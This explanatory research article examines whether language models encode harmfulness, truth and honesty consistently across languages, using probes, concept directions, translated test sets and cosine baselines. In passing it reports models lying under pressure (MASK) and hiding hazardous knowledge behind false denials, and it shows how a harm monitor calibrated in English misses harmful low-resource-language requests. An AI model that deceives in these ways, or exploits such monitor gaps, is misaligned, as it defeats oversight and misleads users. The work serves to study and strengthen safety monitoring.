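# Testing whether language models represent harmfulness, honesty and consent the same way in every language

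## What it would mean for a concept to be language-independent

A large language model learns to predict text, usually in many languages. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers, and some patterns in those numbers track abstract properties of the text, such as whether a statement is true or whether a request is harmful. Researchers can find and measure these patterns, so they can test whether a multilingual model has the same pattern for "harmful" when the request is in English, Arabic or Yoruba. Many of the methods for doing this come from earlier work on aligning word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words) between two languages.

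Whether a model's concept of harm is language-independent matters because developers do most of their safety training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, in English. The text a model learns from before that stage can be just as heavily English. *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) puts the English share at about 90% for Llama 2, an open model family from Meta. If a model has one representation of harm for all its languages, safety training in English may carry over to the others, and so may a monitor that engineers build from English examples. If it has several, developers have to repeat the work language by language.

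*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) reports that three open models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, which have plenty of text on the web, and 43.9% in low-resource languages, which have little. Behaviour alone cannot show whether a model that answers a harmful Swahili request has no internal sign of the harm, or has the sign and answers anyway. Telling these apart requires access to the model's internals, so nearly all the evidence comes from open models, mostly with 3 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

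### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. An activation can be treated as a point in space. For example, (5, 1) is five steps along one axis and one step along the other. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) studies models whose activations contain 3,584 to 5,120 numbers, but an imaginary model with two is enough to show the ideas.

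Each layer adds its output to the list of numbers instead of replacing the list. If a token enters as (1, 0), the first layer adds (0, 2) and the second adds (4, −1), then the activation after the second layer is (5, 1). This running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel between layers.

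Suppose the imaginary model now receives four English requests. The two harmful ones produce the activations (5, 1) and (5, 3), and the two harmless ones produce (1, 1) and (1, 3). The harmful pair averages (5, 2) and the harmless pair (1, 2). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (4, 0). This difference of means is the usual estimate of a concept direction, the direction along which texts that have a concept differ from texts that lack it. Scaled to length one, it is (1, 0). To score a text, we multiply its activation by this direction, entry by entry, and add the products. Each harmful request scores 5 and each harmless one scores 1. Aziz and colleagues compute their harmfulness scores this way, using the activation at a prompt's last token.

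A model's harmfulness direction separates harmful from harmless requests, while its refusal direction, when present, makes it decline to answer. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the two are distinct and that harmfulness appears first in the computation. But researchers use both names for the result of much the same arithmetic. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) subtract the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones and call the result a refusal direction.

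Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. It equals the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists, divided by the product of their lengths as vectors. For (4, 0) and (4, 3) that is 16 / (4 × 5) = 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of two random directions typically differs from zero by only 0.016, so a cosine of 0.5 is a strong resemblance even though the angle is 60 degrees.

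A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from activations. The usual kind is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds a constant and classifies the text as harmful if the total is above zero. With weights (1, 0) and constant −3, the harmful activation (5, 1) gets a total of 2 and the harmless (1, 1) gets −2. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* used 450 examples and more than 3,500 dimensions. With so many more dimensions than examples, a linear probe can fit nearly any labelling of its training examples, so only its scores on texts it has not seen are informative.

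Researchers usually evaluate those scores with AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose two harmful texts score 5 and 3 and two harmless texts score 4 and 1. The harmful text scores higher in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs (all but 3 against 4), so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the AUROC, which becomes important once a second language is added.

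### The language offset

If the four requests are translated into Swahili, their activations might be (0, 5) and (0, 7) for the harmful pair and (−4, 5) and (−4, 7) for the harmless pair. The English activations average (3, 2) and the Swahili activations average (−2, 6). The language offset is the Swahili average minus the English average, or (−5, 4). In this idealized example, every Swahili activation equals its English counterpart plus the offset.

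Real models come close to this picture. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, studied XLM-R, an older model trained to fill in missing words in 100 languages. After subtracting each language's average activation, they found that the regions 88 languages occupied in the middle layers differed about as much as a region differs from a copy of itself rotated by less than five degrees. Shifting one language's activations by the difference between its average and another's made the model predict words in the other language. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that, in a more recent model, one can tell an activation's language by looking at a plot.

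In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) express the same idea as a sum, in which the activation for "the capital of Canada" is an Ottawa part plus an English part, and the activation for the Dutch phrase is the same Ottawa part plus a Dutch part. When they blended the activations of the two phrases, accuracy mostly stayed between that of the two languages, as expected if the activations are such sums.

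Estimating the offset requires parallel sentences, which are translations of each other. If the English sample were about football and the Swahili sample about medicine, the difference between their averages would reflect topic as well as language. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) therefore averages over parallel texts. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) goes further and treats the average over all languages as the content the texts have in common. For the two averages above, that common part is (0.5, 4). Subtracting it from each average leaves (2.5, −2) as the English part and (−2.5, 2) as the Swahili part.

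### Six claims

People who say that a concept is "shared across languages" can mean at least six things. From weakest to strongest, roughly:

1. Decoding: within each language, a probe trained on that language can detect the concept.
2. Ranking: a probe trained on one language puts texts in another language in the right order.
3. Parallel directions: the concept directions computed separately in each language have a cosine near 1.
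4. Match after rotation: a single rotation carries one language's activations onto the other's, concept direction included.
5. Same causal role: adding or removing the direction changes the model's behaviour in the same way in every language.
6. Same boundary: the model draws the line between, say, harmful and harmless where speakers of each language would draw it.

Being decodable in every language is a weak test of whether a concept is language-independent. Xu and colleagues tested seven value concepts, from fairness to harmfulness, in 16 languages, by checking how often the better example of a matched pair scored on the correct side of the worse one. A 560-million-parameter model scored 65% in Chichewa, where chance is 50%, even though Chichewa made up only 0.00007% of its training text. A model could pass this test with sixteen unrelated representations, one for each language. It could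 also pass without using the information the probe finds. Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, asked a 3-billion-parameter Llama model whether Arabic statements were true. Its answers had an AUROC of 0.523, close to guessing, while a probe on the same activations reached 0.871.

Correct ranking in the second language is stronger evidence because the probe was not trained on that language, but it does not require the directions in the two languages to be parallel. If the true direction in the new language differs from the probe's by some angle, the probe keeps a fraction of the separation equal to the cosine of that angle, which is still 0.82 at 35 degrees. Tsatsos observed this between models rather than between languages. Further training rotated the direction separating unsafe from safe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees, but the old probe's AUROC changed by less than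 0.03 on the main test set.

The evidence conflicts on whether refusal directions are parallel across languages. Wang and colleagues found them roughly parallel in the languages they compared, though harmful and harmless prompts were less clearly separated outside English, a difference that cosine similarity does not measure. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that, of four languages, only Belarusian was closely aligned with English. Bashkir had a cosine of about −0.01, but the comparison used layer 30 and Bashkir's refusal signal peaked around layers 35 to 40, so the choice of layer may explain part of the mismatch.

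Matching after rotation is looser than parallelism about the concept itself, because the direction can turn, but stricter about everything else, because the same rotation has to fit all the other activations too. Ahmad and colleagues give a toy case. In English, true statements lie at (2, 1) and (2, −1) and false ones at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), and the model uses the first number to tell them apart. In Arabic, true statements lie at (4, 7) and (6, 7) and false ones at (4, 3) and (6, 3), so the second number now separates them and the first no longer helps. Subtracting the Arabic average, (5, 5), and rotating the result a quarter circle clockwise moves all four points onto their English counterparts. Such a match is informative only if the rotation comes from a broad set of sentences, because some rotation will always align any one direction with any other.

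Two languages' directions for a concept can be similar but affect the model differently, or dissimilar but affect it in the same way. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, Xu and colleagues found that English concept directions were somewhat dissimilar to those of other languages. Yet adding the English harmfulness direction made the same model comply with 94% of harmful requests in the other languages, nearly as many as each language's own direction did (97%). The similarity figures average over seven concepts and the steering result concerns one, so the contrast is only suggestive. Schut and colleagues distinguish a concept space centred on English from a language-neutral one and from separate spaces for each language. In the four open models they tested, steering vectors made from English text worked better than vectors made from the language the model was writing in, which would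 not happen if the space were language-neutral.

The last claim is about people as much as models. Most of these experiments translate English test sentences and keep the English labels, so a model can pass every geometric test by applying an English speaker's idea of harm in every language. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that on questions of duty some cultures put individual responsibility first and others social obligation. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) approaches the problem by computing one direction from literal translations and another from culturally adapted prompts, then comparing both with English.

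### Parallel directions, failing threshold

In the imaginary model, the parallel-directions claim holds perfectly, yet a safety filter can still fail. The Swahili difference of means is (0, 6) − (−4, 6) = (4, 0), the same as in English. An engineer who has seen only English sets the threshold at 3, halfway between the harmless score of 1 and the harmful score of 5.

| Requests | Activations | Score | Verdict with threshold 3 |
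|---|---|---|---|
| English, harmless | (1, 1), (1, 3) | 1 | harmless |
| English, harmful | (5, 1), (5, 3) | 5 | harmful |
| Swahili, harmless | (−4, 5), (−4, 7) | −4 | harmless |
| Swahili, harmful | (0, 5), (0, 7) | 0 | harmless (wrong) |

The filter misses every harmful Swahili request, although the cosine and the AUROC within Swahili are both 1. It misses them because the first entry of the language offset, (−5, 4), lowers their scores. An offset of (0, 4) would not have changed the scores. Pooling the two languages before computing AUROC reveals the problem. The AUROC drops to 0.75 because harmful Swahili requests (0) rank below harmless English ones (1).

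Aziz and colleagues found that, in their three models, harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages, closer to the range where the models do not refuse. Harmful prompts were still distinguishable from harmless ones.

Subtracting each language's own average repairs the imaginary filter, since harmful requests then score 2 and harmless ones −2 in both languages. But the averages must come from the same mix of texts in each language. If the engineer's Swahili sample were all harmful, subtracting its average would put harmful Swahili requests at 0, the new threshold. In a real network, an offset may also do damage that changing the threshold can't undo, because later layers respond to it non-linearly. When Ahmad and colleagues corrected non-English activations inside running models, shifting the average alone produced 43% of the improvement they got from combining the shift with a rotation.

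### One coordinate system or two

Comparing directions across languages assumes that the first number in an English activation measures the same thing as the first number in a Swahili one. Within one multilingual model, this is true in the sense needed for the comparison, because the same weights process both. A layer that responds to the direction (1, 0) responds to it whatever the input language. The model may still represent the languages differently in this space, but one can compute the cosine between the English and Swahili directions without first mapping one language's activations onto the other's.

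Two separately trained models are not guaranteed to share the same axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting every weight matrix that touches it would produce a model with exactly the same behaviour, so what one model stores as (5, 1) another could store as (−1, 5). In practice the axes are not completely arbitrary. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* finds that individual coordinates carry more meaning than the theory allows and tentatively attributes this to the training algorithm, but that is no reason to expect two models to have the same axes.

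Separately trained models do settle on different coordinate systems. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine copies of a 70-million-parameter model that differed in their random starting point. A dictionary of features learned from one copy described another copy's activations worse than a constant guess would, but a single rotation brought it close to its original accuracy. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) ran an equivalent test across languages, using small models each trained on only one language. They searched for a sentence's translation by finding the nearest activation in the other model. This succeeded 0.2% of the time before rotation and 88.7% after one rotation fitted on parallel sentences using orthogonal Procrustes.

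Training on several languages together makes the rotation largely unnecessary. Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) found in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* that joint training aligns the languages even without any shared vocabulary, as long as they share some weights in the upper layers. A cosine near zero between the English and Bashkir vectors for refusal inside one such model is therefore evidence about how that model represents refusal at that layer. If the vectors come from separate English and Bashkir models, a cosine near zero is expected even if both models represent refusal in exactly the same way.

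## Choosing the concept and writing the test sentences

A difference of means picks up every way in which two sets of sentences differ on average. If the harmful requests in a test set are also longer than the harmless ones and come from a different collection, the resulting direction partly reflects length and source. So before measuring any geometry, a researcher has to decide exactly what the concept is and write sentences that differ in that concept and in as little else as possible.

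### Harmfulness and refusal

Chat models mostly refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a direction separating the two kinds of request might represent either harmfulness or the coming refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied the exceptions, which are harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes slightly later because chat models wrap each request in a template that adds fixed markers after the user's text.

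Zhao and colleagues found that, at the last token of the request, a model's representations of harmful requests it answered were close to those of harmful requests it refused. At the last token of the whole prompt, they were close to those of harmless requests it answered. The earlier position therefore seems to track whether the request is harmful, and the later one whether the model will refuse. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1.

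Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues could not use refusals to show that the directions do different things. They instead asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a request could cause harm. For a request about baking a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No", the opposite of what a stronger sign of harm should do. However, answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer, and Zhao and colleagues conceded in a discussion of the work that the refusal direction may act at a shallow level, by eliciting words that usually begin a refusal.

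Further training can make a model refuse less often even though harmfulness can still be decoded from its activations. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that nine copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 34% to 59% of harmful requests after further training on ordinary instructions or code. A harmfulness probe at the request's last token still had an AUROC of 0.999, but at the template's last token the separation between harmful and harmless requests shrank to about 30% of its original size.

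The choice of token therefore affects what a cross-lingual test measures. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* aims to measure harmfulness but takes the activation at the end of the templated prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that refusal is represented. A weaker signal there in Swahili could mean a weaker representation of harm or just a weaker tendency to refuse. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) uses a check that would help. Within a single class of requests, such as the harmful ones, it computes how well the harm score predicts which requests the model refuses. An AUROC above 0.5 means the score partly follows refusal. This check is worth repeating in each language.

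### Truth and honesty

A statement can be honest without being true, because honesty depends on what the speaker believes. Someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia and says so is honest but wrong. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to models by treating a model's consistent answer to neutral questions as its belief, then pressuring the model to say something else. It measures accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts, and honesty by comparing the pressured statement with the belief. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60).

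A test set of true and false statements measures truth, so calling the resulting direction "honesty" is a mistake. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on such statements in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model (*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, 2026). The probes were close to guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the model abandoned its own answer to agree with a user. They did no better when the prompt told the model to play a dishonest person, a setting in which a true statement counts as the lie. A probe trained on all the types of truth and lying together did well on all of them, so the model does have a direction that covers them, but true and false statements alone were not enough to find it.

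Sentences for an honesty test are hard to write because a lie and an honest answer can be word-for-word the same. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied questions about hazardous topics on which a model sometimes hides what it knows. The reply "I do not know the answer." was a lie in 78 cases and honest in 112. But nearly all the lies in the full set were denials of some kind, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge, without looking at activations, ranked lies above honest replies with an AUROC of 0.916.

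To get around this, Al Zami and colleagues varied whether the model knew the answer and put the same denial after every question. They used 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could. The wording of the questions was still a cue, because a text classifier could tell the two sets of questions apart 95% of the time, and 86% of the time in a later set of matched question pairs.

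### Contrast pairs and hard negatives

A contrast pair is two sentences that differ in the concept and match in everything else, including at least topic, length, grammatical form and source. For grammatical form, a question should be paired with a question and a negation with a negation. Source matters because two collections usually differ in style even when they cover the same subject.

Texts that lack the concept are called negatives, and they are hard or easy depending on how closely they resemble the positive examples. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) used easy negatives, contrasting harmful questions with everyday instructions from a collection called Alpaca. The resulting probes were 90% accurate on held-out examples from the same collections and 65% accurate on examples from others. The words they scored as most harmful included "say", "top"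 and "stopped". A hard negative for harm is a question like "How do I kill this?" asked about a frozen computer program. XSTest, a widely used English test suite, consists of safe prompts of this sort and unsafe counterparts.

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) measured how much the choice matters, in English and in five models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Schwarz computed a harmfulness direction by difference of means from broad, separately sourced collections, then tested it unchanged on 70 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one harmless request on the same topic and in a similar form. He did the same with classifiers that use only the words or letter sequences in a request and have no access to the model.

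| What the classifier sees | What it learned from | AUROC, broad collections | AUROC, 70 matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Broad collections | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
| Text only | Broad collections | 0.976–0.987 | 0.535–0.567 |
| Activations | Matched pairs | not applicable | 0.980–0.995 |
| Text only | Matched pairs | not applicable | 0.954–0.955 |

An earlier version of the paper, with three models and 163 pairs, reported a larger fall, to 0.590–0.690. Either way, a near-perfect score on easy negatives is weak evidence that a probe has found the concept, because text-only classifiers score nearly as high. The models do contain the finer distinction, since probes trained on matched pairs can detect it. But text-only classifiers trained on the same pairs can detect it too, so even this careful matching left clues in the wording.

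The direction from the broad collections scored a harmful request above its harmless twin in 83% to 93% of pairs. The AUROC over all 140 requests was lower because it also compares requests from different pairs, and a harmless request on an alarming topic can outscore a harmful request on a mild one. At thresholds set on the broad collections, the scores flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless twins, but at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts. So hard negatives vary in difficulty. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* uses XSTest prompts as hard negatives and finds that they expose failures in low-resource languages, but they were easy for Schwarz's probes.

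The quickest check on a new test set is to classify the sentences using only their length. With each sentence's token count as its score, the AUROC should be near 0.5. An AUROC of 0.3 is as worrying as 0.7, because a probe can use "shorter" as easily as "longer". For *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, the AUROC was 0.688 on the easy set and 0.534 on the XSTest set. Every language needs its own check, since translation can lengthen the sentences in one class more than those in the other. A sensible next step is a text-only classifier like Schwarz's, with both sentences of a pair in the training data or both in the test data.

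### A small set in two languages

Truth makes a convenient harmless example. The following set has eight sentences in English and eight in Spanish.

| English | Spanish | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | París está en Francia. | true |
| Paris is in Egypt. | París está en Egipto. | false |
| Cairo is in Egypt. | El Cairo está en Egipto. | true |
| Cairo is in France. | El Cairo está en Francia. | false |
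| Paris is not in Egypt. | París no está en Egipto. | true |
| Paris is not in France. | París no está en Francia. | false |
| Cairo is not in France. | El Cairo no está en Francia. | true |
| Cairo is not in Egypt. | El Cairo no está en Egipto. | false |

In both languages, every word occurs equally often in true and false sentences, so word counts cannot separate the two. Without the negated sentences in the last four rows, a probe could learn which names go together, such as "Paris" and "France", instead of whether a sentence is true. The negated sentences prevent this because "Paris is not in France" contains the same two names and is false.

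Spanish adds an article to Cairo, which makes half the sentences one word longer. This doesn't bias the test, because the longer sentences are true as often as they are false, and a classifier that uses only word count scores exactly 0.5 in each language. But if the translator wrote "se encuentra en" ("is located in") in the true sentences and "está en" in the false ones, the Spanish direction would partly reflect the choice of verb. A real set needs hundreds of such sentences, with some cities and countries held out for testing.

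### Translating the sentences

Machine translation is cheap enough for almost any project. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (Skórski, 2026) used a Claude model to translate about 50,000 social media posts from English into Polish for about $200. In a sample, a model acting as judge found no problem in 94.6% of posts and serious errors in 1.5%, including reversed meanings and refusals to translate. Refusals are a particular problem for a harmfulness test because they would presumably remove harmful sentences more often than harmless ones. Skórski also found wrong grammatical endings and shifts in tone, such as "sleeping with her" translated as a much coarser Polish phrase. If such shifts fall mostly on one side of a contrast pair, the label can be partly predicted from tone.

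Professional translators cost more and can follow rules that keep a set consistent, but they too have to decide what to preserve. For *Truth Knows No Language*, Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025) commissioned Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish versions of TruthfulQA, a set of 817 English questions built around common misconceptions. They chose not to adapt the questions to local culture, because they wanted the same questions in every language. A question about what US law forbids people to do to a flag is therefore still about US law in Basque. Proverbs were translated literally, so a question about eating an apple a day no longer refers to a familiar saying.

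Calvo Figueras and colleagues then made a second version by machine translation. Six instruction-tuned models of 8 to 70 billion parameters got nearly the same truthfulness scores on both versions, for example 72.2% and 71.3% in Spanish and 55.1% and 56.1% in Basque, compared with 76.5% on the English original. None of the differences between the two versions was statistically significant. But about 100 of the 817 answers were judged differently, often after only a synonym had changed. A change of translator affects averages over many sentences less than it affects individual sentences, which is reassuring for a difference of means but less so for a set of a few dozen pairs.

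Having native speakers write the sentences themselves avoids both the traces of translation and the imported subject matter. But it requires writers and annotators in every language, and the sentences are no longer parallel, so the language offset also includes differences in topic and style. Giving all the writers the same list of topics and sentence forms reduces these differences but doesn't remove them.

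A researcher who can't read the target language often checks a translation by translating it back and comparing the result with the original. The usual score is chrF, which Maja Popović introduced in 2015. It counts shared sequences of characters, normally one to six characters long. Precision *P* is the share of the back-translation's sequences that also occur in the original, and recall *R* is the share of the original's sequences that occur in the back-translation. Each is averaged over the six lengths. The common version gives recall more weight:

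chrF = 100 × 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*)

Suppose the original is "Paris is not in Egypt." and the back-translation loses the "not". Ignoring spaces, *P* is 0.777 and *R* is 0.628, so chrF is about 65. The accurate paraphrase "Paris lies outside Egypt." scores only about 40. Average scores for the translations in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* ranged from 55.5 (Amharic) to 76.6 (Spanish). A translation can score in that range even if it has lost the word that carries the concept.

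Back-translation also tests two translations at once. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) cites early work in which a bad translation of "tit for tat" was translated back into English perfectly, and later work in which round-trip scores tracked human ratings well for whole translation systems but weakly for single sentences. Back-translation is still a reasonable way to find sentences for a speaker to check. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), a chrF comparison separated major errors from the rest with an AUROC of 0.824, on a sample enriched with risky passages. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) had native speakers rate 50 translated prompts per language, a modest amount of work that most studies could manage.

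### What translated labels can test

Even a perfectly translated sentence keeps the label it was given in the original language. In Skórski's posts, English-language annotators had labelled five moral themes, namely care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. He trained one classifier on the English posts and another on the Polish translations, using sentence embeddings from a multilingual model. Over each full collection, the AUROC was 0.001 to 0.019 lower in Polish. This is good evidence that the cues behind the English labels survive translation, at least from English to Polish. The embedding model was built to place translations close together, which favours a small gap, but a second model trained directly on the posts also showed gaps below 0.02.

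No Polish speaker relabeled the posts. Skórski attributes the largest gap, for authority, to cultural differences in how Polish discourse expresses authority. The experiment can't support this, because every Polish sentence was translated from English and kept its English label. He names the lack of labels from Polish speakers as a limitation and suggests that native speakers relabel a sample.

The same caution applies to nearly every experiment on shared concepts. **Translated English sentences test whether the English concept survives translation, not whether the other language's own concept matches it.**

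How much this matters depends on the concept. The labels in the small set above carry over safely, because Paris is in France whatever the language. But people may disagree about whether a remark to an elder is disrespectful or a request for medical advice is harmful, and the other language may have no matching word for consent. For such concepts, speakers of the language should label the translated sentences without seeing the English labels. If their labels differ from the English ones on, say, a fifth of the sentences, a researcher can compute the direction with each set of labels and see which set separates the model's activations better.

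## Comparing a concept's direction across languages

To compare the harmfulness direction in English and Swahili, a researcher gives the model the same harmful and harmless requests in both languages, records the activations at one layer and one token position, and computes the difference between the harmful and harmless means in each language. The researcher then computes the cosine between the two directions. The language offset needs no separate correction because it shifts harmful and harmless activations by the same amount and so cancels in the subtraction.

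A result such as 0.46 is hard to interpret by itself. The model may represent harm differently in the two languages, or it may represent harm identically and the sample may be too small to show it. Or any two sets of translated sentences might give 0.46, whatever they were about. Two baselines help to distinguish these explanations, but the researcher first has to decide where in the model to measure.

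### Choosing a layer and a token

Xu and colleagues found that directions from different languages were most similar in the middle layers and less similar near the input and output, where activations carry more information about the language itself. But a direction can peak at different depths in two languages, as refusal did in English and Bashkir, so comparing them at a single layer can make a shared direction look language-specific. It is safest to compute the cosine at every layer and publish the whole curve. The token position should be chosen with the same care, because activations at the end of the request seem to represent harmfulness, while those at the end of the chat template seem to represent refusal.

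Reporting only the highest cosine tends to overstate the similarity between languages. A model with 32 layers and five candidate token positions yields 160 cosines for each pair of languages, and the largest of them can be high by chance. One remedy is to use half of the sentences to choose the layer and position, for example by picking those where harmful and harmless requests are easiest to tell apart within each language, and then compute the cosine from the other half.

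### Shuffled labels

The first baseline shows what cosines the procedure gives when the labels are unrelated to the concept. The researcher reassigns the labels "harmful" and "harmless" at random, recomputes both directions and their cosine, and repeats this a few hundred times. Shuffled labels usually give cosines further from zero than two random directions would, because activations vary much more along some directions than along others. If the researcher searched over layers and positions with the real labels, they need to repeat that search for each shuffle.

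With parallel sentences, you can shuffle the labels jointly, so that a sentence and its translation get the same label, or separately in each language. In the small set of sentences about Paris and Cairo, a joint shuffle might label all the Paris sentences "true" and all the Cairo sentences "false". The resulting direction would separate Paris from Cairo rather than true from false, and it would probably be similar in English and Spanish because the model represents the two cities in both. Most joint shuffles divide the content less neatly, but they all pick up some accidental difference in it. Shuffling each language separately removes this effect and gives cosines around zero. If a concept's cosine is higher only than those from separate shuffles, its directions in the two languages are similar, but perhaps no more similar than those for an arbitrary difference in content.

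It also helps to compare the cosine for one concept across languages with the cosine for two different concepts. In three models of about 7 billion parameters, Xu and colleagues found that the English and French directions for the same value had an average cosine of 0.92 to 0.95. For different values, such as fairness in English and truthfulness in French, the average was 0.44 to 0.54. Two different values within English were about as similar (0.49 to 0.56), possibly because all these directions partly separate good text from bad. So although a cosine of 0.5 is far above chance, in these models it is weak evidence that a particular value is represented the same way in two languages.

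### The noise ceiling

The second baseline is the noise ceiling, the highest cosine one can expect when directions are estimated from small samples. Two estimates of the same direction, made from different sentences, will not agree perfectly, so the English and Swahili estimates will have a cosine below 1 even if the direction is identical in both languages.

To measure how consistent a concept's direction is within one language, the researcher splits that language's sentences into random halves, computes a direction from each half and takes the cosine between the two. Averaging over many splits gives a stable figure. *Directional coherence and effect magnitude in single-cell CRISPR perturbation responses* (2026) uses much the same procedure, with 50 random splits, to check how consistently a genetic change shifts a cell's measurements. It compares both halves with the same average of untreated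 cells, so an error in that average makes the halves look more alike than they should. To avoid this problem with a harmfulness direction, it is better to split the harmless sentences as well as the harmful ones.

Each half contains only half the data, so its direction is noisier than one computed from the full set. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this. If the halves have a cosine of *h*, two full-sized samples would be expected to have a cosine of

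*r* = 2*h* / (1 + *h*)

For example, 0.67 between halves becomes 0.8, and 0.33 becomes 0.5. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), which measures how irrelevant context changes models' answers, combines this formula with a second one, for two noisy measurements with repeatabilities *r*₁ and *r*₂:

observed similarity = true similarity × √(*r*₁ × *r*₂)

That paper applies the formula to correlations, but geometry shows that it works for cosines too. Suppose the true English direction has length 2 and each estimate adds noise of length 1. In thousands of dimensions, the noise is almost at right angles to the true direction and to the noise in any other estimate. By Pythagoras, each estimate has a squared length of 4 + 1 = 5. Two estimates share only the true direction, so their dot product is 4 and their cosine is 4/5, or 0.8. If the true Swahili direction has length 1 and the noise is the same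 length as before, two Swahili estimates have a cosine of 1/2.

If the true English and Swahili directions are parallel, the product of their true parts is 2 × 1 = 2. The estimates have lengths √5 and √2, so the observed cosine is 2/√10, or about 0.63. The formula gives the same answer, √(0.8 × 0.5) = √0.4 ≈ 0.63. An observed cosine of 0.46 would then imply a true cosine of about 0.46/0.63 = 0.73. This corresponds to an angle of about 43 degrees, compared with 63 degrees without the correction.

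The correction relies on two assumptions that *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) states for brain recordings: each repeat contains the same signal, and the noise in one repeat is independent of the noise in the others. Parallel sentences can violate the second assumption. If the English sample contains unusually many requests about explosives, so does its Swahili translation, which shifts both directions in a similar way. The observed cosine can then exceed the supposed ceiling. Computing the English direction from one half of the sentences and the Swahili direction from the other half avoids this problem.

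A consistent flaw in the test set is harder to correct. If the harmful Swahili sentences are always longer than the harmless ones, every half has the same flaw, and the calculation counts it as signal. The correction also becomes unstable when the measurements for one language are very noisy. With repeatabilities of 0.8 and 0.05, the ceiling is 0.2, so raising the observed cosine only from 0.1 to 0.2 moves the corrected value from 0.5 to 1.

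### Seven values in sixteen languages

Xu and colleagues made the first broad comparison of this kind, which is now mainly of historical interest because its models are several generations old. They computed directions for everyday morality, duty, utilitarian judgement, fairness, truthfulness, toxicity and harmfulness. They used matched pairs of English texts, which they translated into 15 other languages with Google Translate. The number of pairs ranged from 409 for harmfulness to more than 18,000 for utilitarian judgement. They tested models from the Llama 2, Qwen and BLOOMZ families, with 560 million to 70 billion parameters.

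The similarity between languages' directions tracked the mix of languages in the training data. BLOOMZ had the most balanced mix, with English at 30%. In its 7-billion-parameter version, languages that made up at least 1% of the training text mostly had similar directions, except for Spanish, an exception Xu and colleagues could not explain. Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa, each at 0.5% or less, had the directions least similar to the rest. In Llama 2, the non-English directions resembled one another more than they resembled the English one. Similarity did not rise steadily with model size.

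Related languages also tended to have similar directions. In BLOOMZ, Tamil was close to Telugu and Swahili to Chichewa, although all four were far from the other languages. Across all pairs of languages in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the correlation between family relationship and similarity of directions was about zero (−0.04). It rose to 0.77 when Xu and colleagues analysed the pairs that include English and the other pairs separately, then averaged the two results. The 0.77 is imprecise because only 11 pairs include English. The same adjustment raised the correlation in BLOOMZ from 0.16 to 0.36.

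Noise may explain some of the link with training data. The models separated good examples from bad less well in the languages with the least training data, and a weak difference is harder to estimate than a strong one. The cosines for Chichewa could therefore be low partly because noise limits how high they can be, and Xu and colleagues did not measure that limit.

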